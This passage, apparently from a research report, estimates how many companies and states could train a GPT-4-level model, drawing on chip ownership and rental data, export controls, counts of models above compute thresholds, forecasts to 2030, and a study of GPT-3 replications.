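The OpenAI figure is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI calculated how many chips of the types then on sale would draw that much. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives nearly the same figure, 1.64 million.

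Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it comes from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's power at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips.

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than 40% of the 16 million probably in operation. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and other uses, such as choosing the posts and advertisements people see on social media. The leading developers therefore don't have a monopoly on the hardware needed for a training run of GPT-4's size.

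### From chips to clusters

The five largest owners hold 71% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, which leaves 5.8 million for everyone else. That is enough for about 850 clusters of 6,800. If only 16 million were running and everyone else had the same share of them, they could form about 680 clusters.

| Owner outside the largest five | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Clusters of 6,800 |
|---|---|---|
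| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.0 million | 150 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 125 |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 80 |
| Tesla (September 2025) | 0.12 million | 18 |
| Everyone else | 3.3 million | 480 |

These chips could support at most 850 such runs at one time. The number of actors is much smaller, since CoreWeave and xAI alone account for over 200 of the clusters. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialised AI cloud companies in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds for chips, those 15 own fewer than 57,000 H100-equivalents each on average. A run of GPT-4's size needs only an eighth of 57,000, but companies further down the list may own too few even for that.

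The division also treats chips as if anyone could gather them into one place. A bank with 500 chips and a hospital with 300 add to the total, but neither can train the model, and they have no practical way to combine their machines. During training, thousands of chips have to exchange results continually, which requires fast and expensive networking within a site. A data centre that a company built to answer users' questions may lack this networking, since a few chips can handle each answer. Counting chips in H100-equivalents doesn't account for this difference because the unit measures only a chip's rated speed.

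Most chips are also already in use. An owner who commits 6,800 of them to a training run for three months gives up the income from their current use. At CoreWeave, that income was mostly rent from customers such as OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI used about half of the computing on its own chips in 2025 to serve users.

A larger run, needing 170,000 chips, lowers the ceiling to 34 clusters, because that is how many the 5.8 million chips could fill. The table shows few owners with enough chips for even one cluster. CoreWeave and xAI are among them, but Tesla is not. Some Chinese companies might also have enough, but the data do not divide China's total among them. All five developers in the earlier table had more than three times the necessary chips in use, although they would have had to divert chips from other work.

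### Renting

The 850 clusters exclude the chips of the five largest owners, all of which except Meta rent out chips through large cloud businesses. An actor that owns none may therefore have better access to chips than one that owns a few thousand. Virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use belong to cloud companies. If Epoch AI had counted only owners, it would have missed two of the three largest users.

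A run on 6,800 rented H100s for 90 days takes 14.7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Epoch AI assumes for 2025, this costs $29 million. Buying the same number of H100s, at about $35,000 each including the server, costs about $240 million, excluding the building and electricity.

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year, which would raise the rent for the run from $29 million to $38 million. Most actors that could have paid the lower price could also pay the higher one. Availability is probably a tighter limit than price, because the largest developers are renting capacity in very large blocks. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A newcomer that wants 6,800 chips for three months has to compete with customers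 who sign for several years.

Competition for computing power could get worse. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's computing power and expand fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share then doubles to 40% in two and a half years. But the total grows nearly 16-fold in that time, so everyone else has about 12 times as much computing power as before, even though their share falls from 80% to 60%. In this case, the number of actors with enough chips to build a model of a fixed capability can keep growing even as the leaders extend their lead at the frontier. If chip production grew more slowly, the leaders' expansion would leave less for others to rent.

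Customer checks appear to limit renting less than price and availability do. As of early 2026, US export controls allowed Chinese companies to rent leading American chips in data centres outside China, and Epoch AI names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a customer of Oracle's AI cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a bill before Congress that would extend export controls to some foreign remote use of chips in the United States. Cloud companies would then have to do more to verify their customers' identities, as banks do.

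Even without such a law, a customer renting 6,800 chips can hardly stay anonymous, because it has to sign a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. It could still rent through an intermediary or divide the order among several providers, though dividing the order would split the cluster. Identity checks would probably stop few ordinary companies from renting, but they would matter more for actors already under restrictions, such as Chinese developers and sanctioned states.

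### States

A company can use the chips it owns or can rent. A government can also buy time on chips within its borders, or requisition them in an emergency, whoever owns them, so location matters as much as ownership for states. Based on customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. If that share holds for the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, those countries have 3.6 million, enough for over 500 clusters of 6,800. Several dozen governments could thus have enough chips on their territory for one training run of GPT-4's size, depending on how evenly the chips are spread.

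Many governments now pay to increase their share. Nvidia calls purchases "sovereign AI" when non-American governments support them to strengthen their own countries' AI capabilities. These purchases made up about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Nvidia probably sold about two-thirds of its 13 million H100-equivalents that year, so sovereign AI purchases may have amounted to around 1.3 million. Nvidia says most of the demand came from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

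Epoch AI finds that companies, not states, own most sovereign computing projects, and many of these companies are cloud providers that rent out their chips. Counting both the government and the provider would count the same chips twice. A sovereign project adds a new builder only if it gives someone who could not otherwise get enough chips, such as a national laboratory or a local start-up, enough to train a model.

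South Korea's planned frontier programme includes 3.85 trillion won for chips, or about $2.75 billion at an assumed 1,400 won to the dollar. Blackwell servers have cost about $47,000 per chip, and each chip equals about 2.5 H100s, so the money would buy roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, these could perform about 4.6×10^26 operations, 22 times GPT-4's training compute.

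That is an upper estimate. Chip prices may rise, delivery takes time, and the government may divide the chips among several teams. Even so, a middle-sized state that is willing to spend billions and can get the chips delivered can buy enough computing power for a training run far larger than GPT-4's with a single year's budget. By then, the leading developers will have moved further ahead. OpenAI already had more than ten times as many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

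### China and export controls

China's computing power is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting only official purchases and chips made in China. American export controls have banned the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022, but smuggling has partly made up for this. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the computing power in China.

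That implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than OpenAI alone used. That is enough for nearly 300 clusters of 6,800, so China's larger companies can still do a training run of GPT-4's size despite export controls. The same stock could support at most 12 simultaneous runs of 170,000 H100s each, and only if Chinese companies pooled all their chips. Export controls therefore reduce the number of Chinese actors at the frontier much more than the number able to reach an older capability level.

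The largest domestic sites are also comparatively small. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. If Colossus 2 has reached the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that xAI planned, Horinger has about 100,000.

Huawei is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because China cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Chinese chips also have less reliable software. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips but can train on domestic ones at extra cost. Few say they have. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models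 on the company's platform and found only one notable developer, Zhipu AI, whose published training records mention Huawei's chips. DeepSeek has reportedly used them too, but its model documentation doesn't mention them.

American policy on chip exports has both tightened and loosened. McGuire recounts in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Nvidia had made about 250,000 of them by early March 2026 and then reportedly stopped because it was waiting for the Chinese government to allow the imports. Later that month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that production would restart.

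Those 250,000 chips would add substantially to the about 400,000 H100-equivalents that China had officially bought from Nvidia since 2022. The added chips could support 37 training runs of GPT-4's size. How many actors they add depends on both the American and Chinese governments, since China can choose which imports to approve. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the American licence conditions are difficult to enforce once the chips are in China.

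The US Commerce Department has made it harder for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips through foreign branches. BTW Media's *US closes offshore AI chip loophole* reports that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs an export licence for these chips even if the buyer is a subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. The rule concerns buying chips, so a Chinese developer may still get the same computing power by renting them abroad from a foreign cloud company.

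### Gaps in the data

The estimates are most detailed for companies such as Google and Microsoft, which clearly have enough chips for a run of GPT-4's size, so the detail adds little to the count of possible builders. The uncertain cases are among the owners of the 3.3 million H100-equivalents in the table's last row. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of these owners, but they include dozens of specialised cloud companies, large firms that buy their own chips, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. This row probably also includes some of the chips smuggled into China.

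Estimates of who uses AI chips, rather than who owns them, so far cover only the five American developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) says that it would in principle include leading Chinese developers, but that Epoch knows the American industry better. As a result, chips that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia appear under the cloud company that owns them, if they appear at all. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government cannot know how China uses this computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

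Lists of large clusters have a similar bias. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put China's share of performance at 15% in early 2025, but the Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds, because they include only systems that researchers could verify. A cluster that a state built in secret would be missing from these lists, though the state would still have to obtain the chips. Total chip sales are harder to hide than individual buildings, so the world stock is the most reliable of these figures. Even so, Epoch AI cut its ownership total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, some 5%, in April 2026 after finding that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice.

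The data are of little help for small training runs. Epoch AI leaves out gaming chips, which some AI developers use, and its Nvidia figures start in 2022. These omissions don't matter much for a cluster of 6,800 H100s. But by the end of 2026, matching GPT-4 may take only about 110 H100s, and a university or a mid-sized company could assemble that much computing power without appearing in any of these estimates.

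## Counting models above a compute threshold, now and in forecasts

Chip counts show who has the hardware for a training run, but not who has done one. Another method is to count the models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and then the organisations that built them. The most common threshold is 10^25 FLOP, about half the compute used to train GPT-4. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above this threshold pose systemic risk and places extra duties on their developers.

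### Epoch AI's search

Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI had to find candidate models and estimate the compute used to train each one. It reviewed all recent releases from seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. To find lesser-known developers, it searched leaderboards, including two focused on Chinese models, for models that scored about as well as those known to be near the threshold. It also looked at the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face.

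Some estimates of training compute are simple arithmetic. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

When a developer publishes neither figure, Epoch AI infers the compute from test scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute on each curve that matches the model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Since methods improve over time, the curves use only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which get part of their performance from extra compute used when they answer.

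To test the method, Epoch AI left out one model of known compute at a time and predicted its compute from the others. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. Errors of this size can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B was trained with 7.9×10^24 FLOP, but its scores implied 1.5×10^25. DeepSeek-V2's scores implied 4.6 times its true compute.

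Errors like these arise partly because a developer with better methods can match the scores of a larger training run with less compute. They are a problem for a regulator whose rule depends on compute, but they matter less for estimating who can reach a capability level, since scores measure capability more directly than compute does.

Video models don't share standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them on quality with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Its list included video models, such as OpenAI's Sora, that were better than Movie Gen and came from companies with plenty of hardware.

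By mid-2025, Epoch AI's search had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI rates only nine of the compute estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out.

### From models to developers

The list gives models, but a builder count needs actors. Grouping the 33 models by developer gives twelve:

| Developer | Home country | Models above 10^25 FLOP |
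|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 |
| Google | United States | 6 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 |
| Inflection AI | United States | 2 |
| Meta | United States | 2 |
| xAI | United States | 2 |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 |
| Zhipu AI | China | 2 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 |
| Huawei | China | 1 |
| Mistral AI | France | 2 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 |

The twelve developers come from four countries, or five if Google DeepMind, which is based in London, counts as British. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of the 33 models. More releases from these three would raise the model count but not the number of actors.

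The number of developers is sensitive to the threshold. Five of the twelve (Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and Nvidia) have no model above 2.2×10^25 FLOP, so a threshold 2.2 times as high would leave seven. Counting the 22 uncertain models would add developers, but far fewer than 22, because some of the models come from companies already in the table, such as ByteDance, which made the video model Seedance.

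A company in the table may also have lost the ability to build such a model. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, so Inflection might struggle to repeat its earlier work.

A lower threshold includes more models and extends the count further back in time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, which took about 3×10^23 FLOP in 2020. That is about two models per organisation, compared with nearly three in the table above. The choice of ratio can therefore change an actor count derived from a model count by nearly half.

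These two counts give a rough idea of how quickly other organisations follow the first. At GPT-3's compute, the number of organisations grew from one to 29 in a little under four years, or about 2.4-fold a year. At 10^25 FLOP, it grew from one to twelve in the 27 months after GPT-4's release, or about threefold a year. Growth from a single organisation is always steep at first, so neither rate would be safe to project far ahead.

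Bernardi and colleagues credit their figure to Epoch AI's researchers. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, from 18 countries. American organisations developed 43 of them and Chinese organisations 19. Companies alone developed 71, universities two and government institutions two. The researchers searched in 15 other languages to reduce the bias towards English-language news, and found many models they hadn't known about through the Chinese site Baidu.

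Far fewer countries appear at the higher threshold. In a later version of that dataset, Epoch AI lists 45 models from the European Union, but only two of them, both from Mistral, are among the 33 above 10^25 FLOP. Many organisations therefore have some experience of large training runs but have not done one near GPT-4's size.

### Two forecasts

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected the number of such models up to 2030. Epoch AI knew of only one other detailed analysis, published in April.

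The April forecast first projects how much computing power the world will use for AI each year. It then separates the part used for training from the part used for running models. Finally, it divides the training compute among runs of different sizes, following a trend fitted to past models.

Suppose, for example, that developers use 4×10^27 FLOP for training in one year and that, under the fitted trend, a quarter of that compute, or 10^27 FLOP, goes to runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If these runs average 3×10^25 FLOP each, they produce about 33 models. Adding up the counts for all size ranges above a threshold gives the number of new models that year, and adding up the years gives the total.

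The April forecast projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. It also covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, a threshold that rises with the frontier. The median forecast for these models stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. In these forecasts, the number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly, while the number near the frontier hardly changes.

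Epoch AI's own forecast instead starts by projecting the compute of each year's largest training run, based on how much the leading developer will invest in hardware, how much performance each dollar will buy, and how long the run will last. It then projects how many notable models will appear and spreads them over amounts of training compute below that maximum, using the distribution from 2010 to 2024. A model is "notable" if it is highly cited, widely used, state of the art, expensive to train or historically important.

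Three of the inputs vary between scenarios:

| Scenario | Largest cluster, 2030 | Notable models a year, 2030 | Models within a factor of ten of the largest run, 2030 | Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP is about 10 at the start of 2026, 30 at the start of 2027 and 80 at the start of 2028. If the total then grows steadily to 2030, it reaches nearly 140 by the end of 2028, close to the top of the April forecast's range.

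The forecasts differ more about the frontier. Epoch AI's median forecast is 11 models near the largest training run in 2030. This comes from a trend in which the number of such models grows 11% a year, which implies only six or seven in 2025, less than half the April figure for that year. Epoch AI calls the historical trend weak, and the conservative scenario uses the historical median of three models.

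Epoch AI tested its approach by using data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024. Across four thresholds, the predictions were off by an average of five models, and predictions from 2019 data were off by 8.5. Errors of this size are small in a forecast of dozens of models, but large when estimating whether three or eight developers are at the frontier.

Neither forecast projects the number of developers. Epoch AI names this as a useful next step.

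### How many runs fit at the top

The largest run's share of all training compute sets a limit on how many actors can train at the same scale. Let B be the world's training compute for a year and s the share used by the largest run, which then takes s × B operations. If k actors each complete a run of that size, they need k × s × B operations in total. This cannot exceed B, so

k ≤ 1/s

If the largest run takes 50% of the year's training compute, at most two actors can train at that scale, and if it takes 5%, at most 20 can. In Epoch AI's median scenario, total training compute is about five times that of the largest run, so the largest run's share is about 20% and the limit is about five actors.

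This is an upper bound, and the real number will usually be lower because developers also use compute for smaller runs. For models within a factor of ten of the largest run, the bound is ten times higher, which is too loose to be very useful.

The limit holds only for a given B, which would rise if owners moved chips from serving customers to training. It also applies only to a single year. An actor that can't get enough compute to train one of the largest models this year may train one of the same size next year, when there are more chips.

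With a fixed run size F, the limit is B/F, which rises as B grows. If two runs of size F fit into this year's training compute and B grows fourfold a year, eight fit next year and 32 the year after, even without better methods. At the frontier, the largest run tends to grow along with B. If both grow fourfold, s does not change and the limit stays at two.

### The forecasts against 2025 and 2026

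The world has added chips quickly since 2025, but the largest known training run has barely grown. xAI's Grok 3 took 4.6×10^26 FLOP in early 2025, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had grown 4.6x a year, the rate in Epoch AI's median scenario, it would have reached about 5×10^27 FLOP by September 2026, about ten times Grok 4's compute.

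The developers had enough hardware to train more models of Grok 4's size. At 40% utilisation, such a run takes about 160,000 H100s for 90 days, less than 3% of the computing power that the five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large companies spent much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods. Testers did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, so developers had less reason to copy its size.

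If the largest run takes a smaller share of the total, more actors could match it. The stall at the top therefore raises the ceiling 1/s, but it may also mean that the largest run is a worse guide to which models are most capable.

The number of models above 10^26 FLOP also seems to be below the forecast. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has two, Grok 3 and, on a speculative estimate, Claude Opus 4. Adding Grok 4 makes three, while the median forecast was about ten by the start of 2026. But the list gives no compute figure for several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of them may be above 10^26. Missing disclosure probably explains part of the gap, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much.

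The forecast for 10^25 FLOP has held up better so far. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced roughly two models a month above this threshold in 2024. If that pace continued after mid-2025, the total would rise from 33 to about 117 by the end of 2028, which is within the April range of 103 to 306 but near its lower end. A faster pace would move the total towards the middle of the range.

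### Government counts

A government can require companies to report models they have not announced, which outside researchers cannot do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning very capable models. In September it proposed requiring such reports regularly. The proposal would have covered training runs of more than 10^26 operations (Inside Government Contracts, *Every Quarter on the Quarter*, 2024), and owners of large computing clusters would also have had to report.

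*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) gives reasons similar to those for counting builders. The Commerce Department wanted to know how many American companies were developing such models, how many planned to, and how many had the necessary hardware. Companies would have reported every quarter, including on their plans for the next six months.

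Even so, the result would have been of limited use to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The department would have kept the reports confidential, and they would not have covered foreign companies with no American operations. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act could produce a more public count. A developer has to notify the European Commission when a model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The duty to notify applies to models offered in the EU, so the list could omit a model that its developer uses only internally or sells only in China.

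In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued that compute is a poor measure of risk and that a compute threshold could miss capable models that use less compute. It wanted the government to base the threshold on performance instead.

### Builders below the threshold

ITIF's objection is even more serious for counting builders than for regulation. As the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, a threshold that once corresponded to GPT-4's capability soon excludes many of the actors who can build a model that capable.

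DeepSeek is the clearest example. DeepSeek-V3 probably surpassed the original GPT-4, but it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so DeepSeek is not among the twelve developers in the table. Alibaba is also missing, although its Qwen2.5 72B scored like a model above the threshold. A count of twelve actors able to match GPT-4 in mid-2025 would have left out two of China's best-known developers.

Lowering the threshold gives a rough estimate of the size of the omission. At a catch-up rate of 3x a year, matching GPT-4 in May 2025 took about 1.9×10^24 FLOP, and at 6x it took about 4×10^23. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably above 10^23 FLOP by then, compared with 33 above 10^25. Interpolating between these two counts on a log-log scale gives an estimate of about 75 models above the 3x threshold and about 160 above the 6x threshold. With two to three models per developer, that would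 be between 25 and 80 developers instead of twelve.

Those figures are too high for GPT-4's level because they include models trained before the better methods existed. A run of 2×10^24 FLOP in 2022 did not produce a model as good as GPT-4. They are also based on the assumption that every developer is about as efficient as the trend. Efficiency varies widely, so a large run by an inefficient developer can pass the compute threshold and still miss the capability level.

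The same problem affects the forecasts for 2028. At a 3x catch-up rate, 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 would achieve what took about 5.5×10^27 FLOP in March 2023. The 103 to 306 models in the April forecast thus include many that are far better than GPT-4, but leave out every model that matches GPT-4 with less than 10^25 FLOP. The capability achievable with a fixed amount of compute rises over time, though more slowly than the frontier if the largest runs also grow.

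Well below the frontier, even the count of models is incomplete. Of the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, only 84 were notable and had a specific compute estimate, so forecasts based on such models could be too low by a factor of four or more at that level. The gap is much smaller near the frontier, where a model attracts attention as soon as its developer announces it.

Some developers never announce their models. Rahman and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity companies, whose products may contain large models whose details they keep private. Other laboratories may keep a model's existence secret, and the researchers did not know how many had done so. They thought it would be useful to determine which organisations can build large models, but their search did not cover this.

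## Skill and know-how as a limit: the GPT-3 replications

An actor with enough money and chips can still fail to train a model because its staff don't know how. The most detailed study of this limit is Ben Cottier's 2022 work for Rethink Priorities on GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. Cottier, who later led the 2024 paper on training costs, spent about 500 hours on the study and consulted about 30 experts, 17 of whom had experience developing large language models.

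Cottier examined nine models closely, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like", and two were clearly weaker but interesting for other reasons. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, one part of the study, defines a GPT-3-like model as a text-predicting model trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute. The model must also use all its parameters for every token and be trained on enough text for its size. Cottier calls compute a flawed proxy, and at least one model that meets the definition was probably worse than GPT-3.

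### Who built one, and when

Cottier also searched for every GPT-3-like model that developers had announced by September 2022. He found twelve besides GPT-3, which came from ten developers:

| Developer | Model | Training finished (estimate) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Gopher, later Chinchilla | December 2020 (Gopher) | better |
| Naver (South Korea) | HyperClova | May 2021 | possibly as good |
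| AI21 Labs (Israel) | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | June 2021 | similar |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing NLG | July 2021 | better |
| Inspur (China) | Yuan 1.0 | July 2021 | probably similar, in Chinese |
| Baidu (China) | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | September 2021 | probably similar, in Chinese |
| Google | LaMDA-PT, PaLM | November 2021 (PaLM) | better (PaLM) |
| Meta | OPT-175B | January 2022 | similar |
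| BigScience | BLOOM | July 2022 | similar |
| Tsinghua University (China) | GLM-130B | by August 2022 | probably better |

With OpenAI, that makes eleven developers, if Google and DeepMind count separately and the joint Microsoft and Nvidia project counts once.

DeepMind had a better model seven months after GPT-3's publication, but didn't announce it for another year. Anyone who counted announced models in mid-2021 would have missed the first developer to catch up.

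The first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, published in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. Its accuracy was about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average across 14 benchmarks. It was the first model of this quality whose weights were available outside its developer, but Meta gave them only to researchers whose applications it approved. Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could qualify for access.

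Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from such a company working with a university or a state body. One of the smaller companies, AI21 Labs, was a start-up that had reportedly raised $34.5 million. He found no university, volunteer group or government laboratory that had built one of these models alone. But governments did help to pay. BigScience, an open collaboration that Hugging Face helped to start, trained BLOOM with a grant of about $3.4 million worth of computing time from French state agencies. Cottier could not rule out secret projects by intelligence agencies.

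### The cost of the original and the copy

Rethink Priorities gives these estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets for the costs:

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Computing for the whole project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

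The core team includes the people who built and tested the model, but not those who studied its social effects. The whole-project figures are less certain than those for the final run. Cottier assumed that computing for a whole project costs two to five times as much as for its final run, based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion. Later records from actual projects gave a range of 1.2 to 4 times.

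The cost of the final training run fell sevenfold in two years, mainly because of better chips. GPT-3's developers used Nvidia's V100, while Meta used its successor, the A100, which can be up to six times as efficient for this work. At the long-run rate of hardware improvement, 1.4x a year, the cost would only have halved in that time. A new generation of chips can therefore let followers reach a capability level sooner than they would at the long-run rate.

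A follower willing to change the design could have saved more. In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated from its formula that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, would match GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Training the smaller model would take 1.05×10^23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute, and cost about $290,000 on a developer's own chips.

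The smaller model also takes less skill to train. A model with 175 billion parameters does not fit on one chip, so engineers have to split it across many chips and keep them working together. This is much easier with 15 billion parameters. A better method can therefore lower the skill required as well as the cost, but the catch-up rate does not measure the change in skill.

### How money replaces skill

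Cottier estimated that a typical team in 2022 needed about ten people (range 4 to 20) with at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters. About 40% of the people on successful teams worked on infrastructure, such as splitting the model across chips and making training efficient.

A less experienced team can succeed if it has more money. Cottier expressed the trade in a formula for the total computing budget, B:

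B = K × Q × c × D / U

Q is the training compute of the final run and c is the rental price of each operation at a chip's full speed. K is the whole project's compute divided by the final run's, so it rises with every failed attempt. U is utilisation, and D is the fraction of the full rental price that the actor pays. Experienced teams have a lower K and a higher U. Cottier assumed owning the chips reduces D to 0.3.

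For GPT-3's compute on A100s at 2022 prices, Q × c comes to about $0.8 million. The other values depend on the team:

| Team | K | U | D | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own chips | 2 | 50% | 0.30 | $1.0 million |
| Start-up with four engineers, each with a year's experience | 4 | 40% | 0.35 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them | 5 | 30% | 0.63 | $8.6 million |

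The last team needs nearly nine times the budget of the first. Skill, through K and U, accounts for a factor of about four, and cheaper access to chips accounts for the remaining factor of two. A team that rents chips at a low price can therefore make up for part of what looks like a lack of skill.

Rethink Priorities estimated that only the top three to seven AI laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with a computing budget of about $2 million ($0.5–5 million). Cottier was more than 80% confident that Google Research, DeepMind and OpenAI could have done so, and gave Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Baidu at least a 10% chance each. With about $10 million ($3–30 million), four people with two years of joint experience would have been enough to replicate it. Cottier was 70% confident that these conclusions were roughly right.

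The values for each team are informed guesses, and one real project does not fit them well. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, trained the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX-20B, and two people did most of the work. They reached 38% utilisation and used only a third of their compute for preliminary work, which gives a K of 1.5, lower than Cottier's value for the best laboratories. Stella Biderman, one of the two, called the case exceptional. The group had already trained several smaller models, had talked at length with researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and "probably got a bit lucky".

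### What a count by money alone gets wrong

Cottier guessed that thousands of companies, and most states, could have paid for a GPT-3 replication. But only eleven developers had built a GPT-3-like model by September 2022. Many of the others did not want to build one, so a lack of skill does not explain the whole difference.

Cottier's forecast separates the effect of skill from that of money more clearly. He reasoned that a threefold fall in cost would let about ten times as many actors afford to build such a model, because a few organisations hold much of the world's capital and many hold a little. About ten actors had built GPT-3-like models by August 2022, so he expected about 100 more within two years if skill were no barrier, and lowered that to 20 after allowing for skill.

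The lower forecast was roughly right. Before the two years were up, Epoch AI counted 29 organisations with a model that used more compute than GPT-3, close to the total of 30 that Cottier's forecast implies. But the match is partly luck. The cheaper design needs less compute than GPT-3 used, so the 29 omit some developers that could match GPT-3, and both figures omit actors who could have built a model but didn't want to. Even so, ignoring skill would have made the forecast several times too high.

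Counting only organisations that have both the money and the skill would also miss sponsored teams. A team of four with the right experience would rarely have $10 million unless it worked for an AI company. Sponsors can supply the resources such a team lacks, as the French agencies did for BLOOM. Cottier gave only a 10% chance that a Western state agency would give an academic group $10 million or more for a large language model within five years. Sponsorship is much easier to find for a cheaper model.

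### The group that never built a full-size model

EleutherAI shows why an actor that has not built a model may still be able to build one. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the group in July 2020, according to its own account, as a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper about the group's methods, says that working in public attracted participants from non-traditional backgrounds.

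EleutherAI had no money for chips. Its *Year One* describes a deal in which CoreWeave would provide, for free, enough chips to train a model of GPT-3's size, and the volunteers would publish the weights. But CoreWeave had a limited budget and chips were scarce, so the group stopped at 20 billion parameters. GPT-NeoX-20B performed worse than GPT-3, and Cottier counted the project as a failed replication.

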